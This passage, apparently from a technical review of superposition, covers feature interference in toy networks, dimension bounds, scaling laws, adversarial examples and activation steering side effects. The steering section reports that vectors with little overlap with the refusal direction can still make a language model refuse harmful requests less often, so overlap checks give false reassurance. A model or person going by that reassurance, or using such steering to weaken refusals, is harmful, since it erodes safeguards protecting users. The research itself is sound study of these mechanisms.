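(κ − 1) × [sum over features of (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)²] + 2 × [sum over pairs i ≠ j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²].

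The first sum measures how far each feature's weight is from its correct value. The second measures interference, the unwanted products such as x₁x₂ that overlapping features add to the output. Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴ for a feature with variance 1. It is high for a feature that is usually near 0 and occasionally large. As κ rises, getting the weights right matters more relative to avoiding interference.

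If each write direction has the best length for its share, the value of a little more room for feature i is

2 × [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

When the kurtosis κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so each further increase in Cᵢ brings less benefit and sharing dimensions can help. When κ is below 3, the denominator shrinks, and each of the d most important features gets its own dimension. When κ is exactly 3, as in a normal distribution, each increase brings the same benefit.

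Sparse features pass this test easily. If a feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around 0, its kurtosis κ is 9/(5p), which is above 3 whenever p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, κ is 18. Even then, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The best solution has a cutoff λ, which depends on the number of dimensions. Features with an importance above λ get their own dimension, and those below 2λ/(κ − 1), about 0.12λ when κ is 18, get none.

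The exact threshold of 3 is specific to this task. The features in the original toy model are never negative, and its ReLU treats positive and negative overlaps differently. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern when they replaced the squares with ReLUs or a similar smooth function. Common features each got a full dimension or none, while rare features shared dimensions. But the geometry differs between the tasks. In theirs, all sharing features overlap in one large group, whereas the reconstruction task favours small separate groups such as opposite pairs. The trade-off that produces the regular shapes is therefore a better basis for predictions about other networks than the shapes themselves. Elhage and colleagues say the shapes seem "too elegant to be true" and suspect that they are partly peculiar to the toy model.

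### Partial and full representation

A language model presumably has far more features and dimensions than these examples. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the original toy model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features and an average of 50 active per input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were all statistically identical. Some were represented, with write directions of normal length, while the others had write directions of almost zero length. Wider networks represented more features, and sufficiently wide ones represented all of them.

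Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues show why stopping at d features is never best when features are rare and independent. The network can always add another feature that points in the opposite direction to an existing one. With p = 0.005, as in their experiment, this removes about 0.0066 from the total error across all features and adds only 0.00003, because the two features are rarely active together.

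As interference builds up, storing another feature reduces the loss by less. Leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any network width. Storing it adds interference, which grows with k, the number of features active at once, and falls as the network gets wider. The two effects balance at a critical width proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the total number of features, and above this width the network represents every feature. For k = 50 and n = 10,000, the critical width is about 265 dimensions, times a constant of order one that the approximation doesn't determine. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features, and extra dimensions reduce it only slowly. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the network's width.

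When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and gives them more capacity. It then needs a greater width to represent every feature than it would if all were equally frequent, because storing the rarest ones barely reduces the loss, but its total loss is lower. Guo and colleagues treat interference as normally distributed noise and cover only very simple kinds of correlation between features.

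### When overlap helps

Features of real text are strongly correlated. Elhage and colleagues tested a few simple cases of correlation. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, which caused no harmful interference. Features that always occurred together got orthogonal directions if there was room and neighbouring ones otherwise. As features became more common, neighbouring pairs merged into one direction that stored only their sum. Apart from these mergers, the best direction for a feature still seemed to be the one that caused the least interference.

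Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this picture is incomplete. They kept the ReLU network but replaced the artificial features with 10,000 common words from Wikipedia articles. Each input represented a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and each feature was 1 if its word occurred in the block and 0 otherwise. The correlations between features therefore came from real text, but they still knew every feature's true value.

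In the simplest case, two features are always equal and the network gives both the same write direction, with length √(1/2). The reading of feature 1 is then x₁/2 + x₂/2, which equals x₁, so half of the correct reading comes from interference. The squared lengths of the two write directions add up to 1, whereas separate directions would need 2. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights and so favours such solutions.

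The same idea works for larger groups. If the values of n features vary along only d independent patterns on real inputs, a linear reading can recover all the values from d dimensions. An exact linear reading of every possible combination would require n dimensions, but most combinations never occur. With d patterns, the squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to d, whereas features that rely on the ReLU to filter out interference each need a length near 1, so their squared lengths total about n. Real text fits this description only approximately, so the ReLU still has errors to remove.

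Prieto and colleagues first tested this with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle that matched their correlations, as a purely linear network does. Once it had six dimensions, enough to give each pair of features its own, it switched to placing the two features in a pair in opposite directions. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

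In the Wikipedia network, the twelve months formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. No month was orthogonal to the others, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Seasonal words lay near the matching months. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network gave it a value of 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" raised this value, and context improved it in 81% of the test blocks that contained "Christmas". If all twelve months occurred together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives when related words were present but "Christmas" was absent, but they also lowered the value for "Christmas" when it appeared in unusual contexts.

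Both kinds of overlap occurred in the same network. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The threshold for counting a word as recovered was an R² of only 0.5, so many of these words may have been recovered imprecisely.

Words with related meanings, such as verbs, names and sports, also formed clusters. The clusters were clearest with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. A small transformer trained to output which words had appeared so far showed both the clusters and the circle of months. Similar patterns occur in language models, and correlation in the training text is now a plausible explanation for some of them.

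A feature's position can be informative even if the network barely represents the feature itself. Words with an R² below 0.3 still appeared in sensible clusters because the network stored what they had in common with more frequent words. So finding "astronomy" next to other sciences does not show that the network can detect when that particular word is present.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that correlated features get orthogonal directions when possible. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments, no small set of patterns accounted for most of the variation, so a network that stored only the strongest patterns could not distinguish paired features. In text, a few patterns of co-occurrence explain much more of the variation. The researchers do not have a complete rule for when a network will use helpful overlap and when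 it will filter out interference.

A circle or map can appear even without any correlation between the inputs. In one experiment, a network learned to tell which of two US cities lies further in a given compass direction, including the diagonals. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 98% originally, 93% with only the coordinate directions kept, and 22% with those directions removed. The map comes from two numerical features, so the network need not represent a thousand cities as separate features with overlapping directions. Interpreting such a shape requires knowing whether the items it represents occur together in the data and which values later layers use.

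### From toy models to language models

In the toy models, rare features, a narrow layer, a nonlinear readout and ordinary training are enough to produce superposition. Because the researchers choose the features, they can measure every overlap and every error. They can also change one condition at a time, which is how they know that the features' rarity, importance and correlation affect how their directions are arranged.

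Nobody has a list of the features a language model represents. Researchers have to estimate the features' directions first, and a wrong list gives the wrong overlaps. For example, if a model arranges the months in a circle, the circle could count as twelve features with overlapping directions or as two numbers that give the time of year. Only the first description implies more features than dimensions.

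Toy networks and language models also have different training goals. A toy network has to recover every feature, weighted by an importance that the researchers set, while a language model has to predict text, and its later layers need not recover a feature's exact value. A language model can also learn separate directions for reading and writing a feature, so an overlap that would be harmful in the toy model may cause little trouble. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

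Researchers can test some of the theory's predictions without a full list of features. For example, it predicts that loss should fall in proportion to 1/d once a model represents nearly everything, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a relationship in open language models. Shi and colleagues accept the match but don't think it proves that interference between features is the cause.

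## How much do overlapping features interfere, and what harm does it do?

Two overlapping features cause an error only when the network reads one of them while the other is active. The size of the error depends on the overlap, the read direction, and how active the other features are.

### Signal, cross-talk and noise

Suppose the activation vector is the sum of the write directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a remainder e that no feature accounts for:

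h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ + e.

Reading feature i means taking the dot product of h with the read direction rᵢ. The result has three parts:

rᵢ·h = (rᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + [sum over j ≠ i of (rᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ] + rᵢ·e.

The first term is the signal, which equals the feature's value if rᵢ·wᵢ = 1. The middle sum is cross-talk, or interference from other features. The last term is noise.

Cross-talk from different features can be positive or negative, so much of it may cancel. Suppose 100 features are active with a value of 1, and each overlaps the read direction by either 1/64 or −1/64. With random signs, the total is typically about (√100)/64, or 0.16. If all the overlaps are positive, the total is 100/64, or about 1.56, which is larger than the signal from a feature with a value of 1. A network can therefore work well on ordinary inputs and still fail on an input that makes the cross-talk add up.

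If the features vary independently around 0 with the same variance σ², the average squared cross-talk is σ² times the sum of the squared overlaps (rᵢ·wⱼ)². The average error therefore depends on how small the squared overlaps can be.

### The smallest possible overlap

Suppose all write directions have length 1 and each feature's read direction is the same as its write direction. If there are more features than dimensions, the squared overlaps have a minimum total:

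sum over i ≠ j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − d)/d.

To see why, we can put the dot products between all the write directions in an n × n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n, and so do the table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main axes. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions have only d coordinates. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal n/d, giving n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − d)/d as the smallest possible sum of squared dot products between different directions.

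For five directions in a plane, the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, counting each pair twice. The regular pentagon reaches this minimum, because each direction's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5.

Dividing the minimum by the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The worst pair must overlap at least as much as the average, so

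largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, and directions 120 degrees apart achieve it. For five directions, the bound is 0.61, but the worst pairs in the pentagon overlap by 0.81, so an arrangement with the smallest total overlap need not have the smallest worst overlap. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√d, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, as in the earlier example.

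### What separate read directions can achieve

Suppose three features are written along the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Using separate read directions can reduce the cross-talk between them but cannot remove it all. Reading the first feature along (1, 0) gives squared overlaps with the other two that add up to 0.36. Reading it along (1, −0.29) lowers the sum to 0.22 and keeps the signal at full strength. Choosing the best read direction for each feature lowers the total across all three from 2.0 to about 1.69.

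The total can't fall below 1.5 for three features in two dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the same minimum applies to any read directions that keep every signal at full strength.

Scaling down a reading can lower its average error, even though this also weakens the signal. In the pentagon, reading every feature along its own write direction at full strength gives a total squared error of 7.5σ². Multiplying all the readings by 0.4 reduces the error to 3σ², because the reduction in cross-talk outweighs the loss of signal. Shi and colleagues show that when the write directions are spread evenly, the best linear readings have a total error of (n − d)σ², which is smaller than the full-strength error by a factor of n/d. However, scaling down a reading shrinks the signal and the cross-talk by the same factor, so their ratio stays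 the same.

Low cross-talk is also poor evidence that training has found a clever arrangement. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum cross-talk. They also examined 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. Even with the best read directions, these had 0.6% to 20% more cross-talk than the minimum. Autoencoders trained on randomly initialised copies of a model came within 0.7%, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned. The excess need not make the trained models less accurate, because the minimum counts all overlaps equally, while a network can tolerate large overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

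### When two inputs give the same activation

Even the best arrangement of directions can make some combinations of features indistinguishable. The toy model's triangle is an example. Suppose its features are never negative and its write directions are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU recovers all three values exactly.

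If features 1 and 2 are both active with a value of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the negative reading, which leaves the right two features at half their correct values. Because at least one feature is inactive, a better decoder could recover the correct values. It would subtract the lowest reading from all three, giving 1.5, 1.5 and 0, then multiply by 2/3 to get 1, 1 and 0.

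If all three features have the value t, their vectors sum to (0, 0), the same activation as when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish the two cases, and the error can be arbitrarily large because t can be. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values never changes the activation vector, so the values can be recovered only if the combinations that occur are restricted.

### What sparsity, thresholds and biases can repair

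Sparsity makes cross-talk less frequent, though it doesn't change the overlaps. It also makes combinations like the one above less likely. If each of the three features is independently active 1% of the time, all three are active on one input in a million.

Sparsity alone doesn't make linear readings reliable, because even one active feature can cause false readings of the others. If two features point in opposite directions and are read through a ReLU, the readings fail only when both features are active.

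A negative bias removes small positive cross-talk, but it distorts the signal even if the network compensates with longer write directions. In the pentagon, one active feature with a value of 1 gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.309. A squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 remove these false readings and keep the active feature's reading at 1. But a feature with a value of 0.5 then gets a reading of about 0.28, and any value below about 0.31 gets a reading of 0.

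A threshold works well if the network only needs to detect whether a feature is present. For features with values of 0 or 1 and a full-strength signal, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer whenever the sum of cross-talk and noise is smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. In the example with 100 active features, typical cross-talk of 0.16 is harmless, but cross-talk of 1.56 makes an absent feature seem present.

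### Does interference explain why wider models do better?

As language models grow, their loss (prediction error) falls along a fairly smooth curve. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes part of this curve to interference between features. If a model of width d represents far more features than it has dimensions, the average squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/d. If the loss comes mainly from these overlaps, doubling the width should halve it.

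They tested this on a version of the small ReLU network with 10,240 features. They controlled how many features the network represented by adjusting its weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Strong decay made the network leave out rare features. Reversed decay, which pushed the write directions towards length 1, made it represent nearly all of them.

When the network left features out, its loss followed a power law in the width d only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law. When it represented nearly all of them, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, whether the frequencies declined linearly, exponentially or as a moderate power law. With steeper power laws, the loss fell faster than 1/d. Liu and colleagues changed the amount of superposition while keeping the data and widths the same, so the experiment is good evidence that interference causes this pattern in the toy model.

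For real models, they can only show that the data fit. They examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the matching row of the output matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between the rows fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted the loss with the formula

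loss = C/dᵃ + constant,

where the constant covers errors that do not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size, close to the predicted 50%. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlaps in the output matrix add little support for the causal claim, because random directions in d dimensions also have an average squared overlap of about 1/d. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers. Depth also increases with width in these model families, and Liu and colleagues expect limited depth to add about as much loss as limited width, so the fit can't separate the two effects.

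Other theories predict that loss falls as a power of model size, either because larger models approximate the patterns in the data more finely or because they learn more separate skills, whose importance follows a power law. One theory predicts the same 1/d relationship because a wider network averages over more noisy parts that do the same job, although Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to models with more capacity than their task requires. A stronger test would be to change the overlaps in a language model of fixed width and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

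### Are adversarial examples caused by interference?

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the model give a wrong answer. Interference could explain why such small changes work, because they can slightly activate many features whose overlaps all push the same reading in the same direction. Ordinary inputs rarely do this, so training does little to prevent it.

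Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition developed, their toy model became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. They hesitated to apply this to real networks because other theories already explained adversarial examples well.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and made the features rarer to increase superposition. Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. In the reverse experiment, training the networks on adversarial examples made them less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension.

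In the toy model, changing either property changes the other. But making features rarer also changes the inputs on which the researchers measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the measured effect smaller, because fewer active features leave fewer ways to influence the output.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that others had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But reconstruction could improve for other reasons. Shi and colleagues cite Bereska and colleagues, who used a different measure and found that the effective number of features can increase with robustness. The results for real networks therefore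 depend on an uncertain measure of superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a classifier's final layer, where each class has a known read direction, so they did not need to discover the features. They trained small networks on artificial data with more classes than dimensions. From the weights, they calculated which small change to an input should most effectively move it from one class towards another. The attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted changes, where 1 is a perfect match.

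Interference also helped explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Separately trained networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way when correlations in the training data led them to, and 98% of attacks then transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and 5% transferred. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

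These experiments show that interference is enough to create adversarial examples in a simple network. The match with the predicted attack is weaker evidence on its own, because the same formula gives the best attack on any linear classifier, including one whose classes do not overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. With ten image classes, the overlaps between class directions correlated with how an attack affected the other classes at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Shi and colleagues note that the classifiers' resistance to attack was low and roughly constant across these widths. Widening the layer should have increased resistance if overlap there were the main weakness, so in these classifiers overlap seems to explain how an attack affects the other classes better than it explains why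 the attack succeeds.

The best-known rival explanation is that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help with classification but are easy to disrupt. Other explanations involve the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the shape of the boundaries between classes. These causes can operate together. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on which other features its direction overlaps.

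*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two main accounts. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested. On this view, superposition decreases because the network drops fragile features, so it remains unclear how much the lower interference itself improves robustness. The result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks could change the input by a total length of about 1, enough to overwhelm any one of them.

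### Does pushing one trait shift others?

According to the cross-talk formula, steering with a vector v at strength α changes the reading of feature j by α(rⱼ·v), where rⱼ is the feature's read direction. An unrelated trait should therefore shift whenever its read direction overlaps v.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects of steering for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They made each steering vector from the average difference between activations on prompts that encouraged a behaviour and prompts that suppressed it. They steered the models at several strengths, and another language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours.

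Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Most effects grew roughly in proportion to the strength within the tested range, unlike those of Hewitt's specially optimised vectors.

The overlap between two steering vectors poorly predicted these side effects. Even the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason a similarity score is limited is that it gives a single value for each pair, while the side effects often depend on which of the two vectors is used for steering. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had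 opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

This rules out an explanation based only on the overlap between steering vectors, but it doesn't rule out cross-talk. If the model reads and writes features along different directions, r₂·w₁ and r₁·w₂ can have opposite signs. Ong and colleagues used a similar idea to forecast side effects without steering the model. They estimated how a steering vector would change as it passed through several layers, then measured its overlap with a probe for each other behaviour. Among the 10% of effects they predicted would be largest, the forecasts had the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Across all effects, the rank correlation between forecasts and measurements was only 0.27 to 0.39.

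Studies of personality traits also give mixed results. In one experiment, *PERSONA* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.601 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless". Steering towards "nervous" also made the model more careless, but this side effect was 18% as large as the main effect, rather than the 60% expected from the overlap alone.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that the steering vectors for the five main personality traits depended on one another in two model families. They also tried making the vectors orthogonal to remove the overlap, but according to Ong and colleagues, this did not eliminate the side effects. Later layers may still read several traits from each adjusted vector.

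Another explanation is that the vectors do not represent separate traits. In Ong and colleagues' data, a single pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones with more initiative and explanation, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits in a different model and found that all of them mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration affected autonomy more than the traits they were meant to control. The prompts used to make such vectors may differ in a general tendency as well as the intended trait, which would give each vector the same unwanted component.

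Some side effects may also follow from the behaviour itself. A model that gives more thorough answers has more chances to mention uncertainty, even if the two traits have orthogonal directions. Differences in response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, but behaviours can affect each other in other ways too. Strong steering can also damage the response as a whole. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that responses became steadily less coherent and relevant as steering strength increased, while the intended trait peaked at low or moderate strengths.

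These studies show that steering causes side effects, but not how much of the harm comes from interference between separate features. This uncertainty matters because some researchers check a steering vector's safety by measuring its overlap with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and treat a small overlap as reassuring. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this overlap and the measured change in refusals, so a vector with little overlap can still make a model less likely to refuse.

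## How many features can one layer hold, read out and compute with?

Interference grows with the number of features active at once, which limits how many features a layer can use. The limit depends on the task, and published limits that seem to conflict often apply to different tasks. Fitting many nearly orthogonal directions into d dimensions is easier than recovering the features' values from an activation vector. Recovering them with a fixed linear readout is harder than recovering them when any method is allowed. Computing new features from them is also limited by the number of weights.

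Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 dimensions and n = 1,000,000 on/off features, of which k = 20 are active on each input. Each feature has a random direction of length 1, which is both its write direction and its read direction. The layer then holds about 244 features per dimension, but no two features' directions lie on the same line. Most of the theorems leave out constant factors, so the numbers for this example are rough. Logarithms are natural unless a base is shown.

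### Nearly orthogonal directions

In high dimensions, random directions are nearly orthogonal, and Garg and colleagues give the standard calculation. Each coordinate of each direction is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The dot product of two directions is then a sum of d terms, each 1/d or −1/d, and most of them cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, or 1/64 in the example. To reach a larger value μ, far more terms than usual must have the same sign, and the probability of this falls exponentially with d:

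P(|wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ μ) ≤ 2·exp(−dμ²/2).

With n directions there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps by μ or more is below n²·exp(−dμ²/2). If this bound is at most 1, the probability is less than 1, so at least one arrangement keeps every overlap below μ. The number of directions can therefore be as large as exp(dμ²/4), which grows exponentially with d. For example, 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2, and doubling the number of dimensions squares this figure.

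The largest overlap between any two of the million random directions in the example is about 0.12 by the same formula. But the formula only applies to pairs of directions, and the activation vector is a sum of twenty.

### Recovery by any method

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Here the long list is the n feature values, and the measurements are the d coordinates of the activation vector. In 2006, Candès, Tao, Donoho and others proved that on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions are enough to exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero values. The method is to choose the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the given activation vector.

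For this to work, different lists must give different activation vectors. If two lists with at most k nonzero values each gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k features whose directions cancel out. So no combination of at most 2k features may come close to cancelling. Random directions usually meet this condition, but directions can be well apart and still fail it, as the toy model's triangle shows.

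The logarithm comes from the number of possible combinations. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features out of a million, so it takes about 338 bits to specify which ones are active, close to k·log₂(n/k) = 312. If noise or rounding limits each coordinate to a fixed number of levels, the layer needs a number of dimensions proportional to this. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a sharper result, that about 2k·log(n/k) dimensions are enough for typical inputs when features are nonnegative and there is no noise. That is about 430 dimensions in the example, and the layer has almost ten times that many.

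### One fixed linear readout

Compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron takes one dot product, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold n features if each feature has a single fixed read direction. For every feature, the reading must be within ε of the true value on any input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. They proved that order k²·log n dimensions are enough and that at least order (k²/log k)·log(n/k) are necessary.

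For a fixed number k of features active together, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d. The number of dimensions needed depends mainly on k. Doubling k requires roughly four times as many dimensions, compared with about twice as many in compressed sensing.

Garg and colleagues prove that order k²·log n dimensions are enough by choosing random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, where ε is the allowed error. At most k features interfere with any reading, each by less than ε/k, so the total interference stays below ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula for nearly orthogonal directions gives d = 4k²·log(n)/ε², which is about 88,000 dimensions for the example with ε = 0.5.

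The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover arrangements in which read and write directions differ. The proof uses the table of dot products between all n read directions and all n write directions, which has at most d independent rows and diagonal entries close to 1. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. If d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than ε/k, so one feature interferes with another by more than this amount.

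A single interfering pair does not spoil a reading, but the theorem also applies to the smaller table for any group of n/(4k + 1) features, so every group of that size contains an interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network of points must have, there are at least 2kn interfering pairs in total. That is an average of 2k per reading, so at least one feature's reading picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k others. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. If only those k features are active, all at full strength, their interference adds up to more than ε.

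Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the order of this limit. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, then the dot product must be above some threshold in exactly the same cases. Garg and colleagues show that nearly the same proof applies to such thresholds.

### Why reading usually works

The example has 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than the 88,000 this construction needs. A linear readout still works almost every time on ordinary inputs.

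The reading of an absent feature is the sum of its overlaps with the 20 active features. Each overlap is typically 1/64 in size and has a random sign, so the total is typically √20/64, or about 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 is about seven times as large, and a normally distributed reading exceeds it about four times in 10¹³. With a million features, the largest false reading on a typical input is about 0.34, and only about one input in two million should produce any error.

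If all 20 active features overlapped a read direction by the largest value in the layer, their interference would be about 2.3, more than twice the signal from the feature itself. This is an upper bound, because few features have even one neighbour that close. If the 20 active features were the ones that overlap most with a particular read direction, their interference would still total about 1.35. Eight well-chosen features are enough to push the reading of an absent feature above 0.5.

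Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a guarantee for the typical case. Suppose someone chooses the k active features first and then draws all the directions at random. Without other noise, every reading is within ε of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·log(2n/δ).

The formula gives a number of dimensions on the order of k·log n. For the example, with an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 3,100.

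This result and the one by Garg and colleagues are consistent because interference adds up differently in the two cases. If the choice of active features is independent of their directions, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel and the total interference grows like √(k/d), so d must grow in proportion to k to keep the total below a fixed error. If someone chooses the features to cause an error, the overlaps can all have the same sign and the total grows like k/√d, so d must grow in proportion to k². In both cases, the logarithm comes from having to get all n readings right.

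Vompa's formula also shows where the extra factor of k comes from. A random arrangement may be very unlikely to fail on one particular set of 20 features, but there are 4 × 10¹⁰¹ such sets. To rule out failure on any of them, the allowed failure probability δ has to be smaller by about that factor. This adds roughly k·log(n/k) to the logarithm, which raises the number of dimensions needed from order k·log n to order k²·log(n/k). The example would need about 40,000 dimensions, which is below the earlier estimate of 88,000 but still about ten times as many as the layer has.

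Vompa's guarantee is for a fixed set of active features and random directions, whereas a trained network has fixed directions and many different inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for fixed directions. If the directions overlap only slightly and are spread evenly through the space, then for most random inputs with up to order d/log n features active at once, a ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are active.

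They also give an exact test for the worst case when features are on/off and at most k are active. For each feature, the test adds its k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. Positive overlaps can make an absent feature look present, and negative ones can make a present feature look absent. A bias can separate the two cases on every such input only if the total is less than the squared length of the feature's write direction. If this holds for every feature, the readout never fails on these inputs.

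For the random directions in the example, the test allows only about six active features. Under the Welch bound, the largest overlap among a million directions must be at least 1/64. If every overlap equalled 1/64, the test would allow 32 active features. A formula from Li and colleagues puts the limit at around 60 for random inputs.

These calculations may be too optimistic for trained models because the typical-case results assume that which features are active is unrelated to their directions. In text, related features such as "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and can have similar directions, so their overlaps may add up instead of cancelling. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before no linear rule can reliably detect some feature. All 40 published matrices they examined reached this point sooner than random matrices of the same shape, by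 4 to 40 active features. This limit describes the worst case for one feature, so most readings could still work well.

A network could also read features in several steps. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle do this, and tested sparse autoencoders that do. An ordinary sparse autoencoder detects all features in one step, while one of the alternatives finds a feature, subtracts its contribution and then looks for the next. Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually raises the model's loss. With 32 steps of the subtraction method, the increase fell from 0.056 to 0.020 for the image model CLIP and from 0.100 to 0.041 for the language model Qwen3-4B. Another method, which corrects all the values together in each step, also helped with CLIP, but with 16 steps it made the result for Qwen worse. Better reconstruction would not prove that the models themselves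 read features in steps.

### Computing new features

A layer also has to compute new features from old ones. Researchers often study AND, which could combine "French" and "formal" into "French and formal". One neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but a million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, too many for each pair to have its own neuron.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues in which pairs of features share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random selection of features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both.

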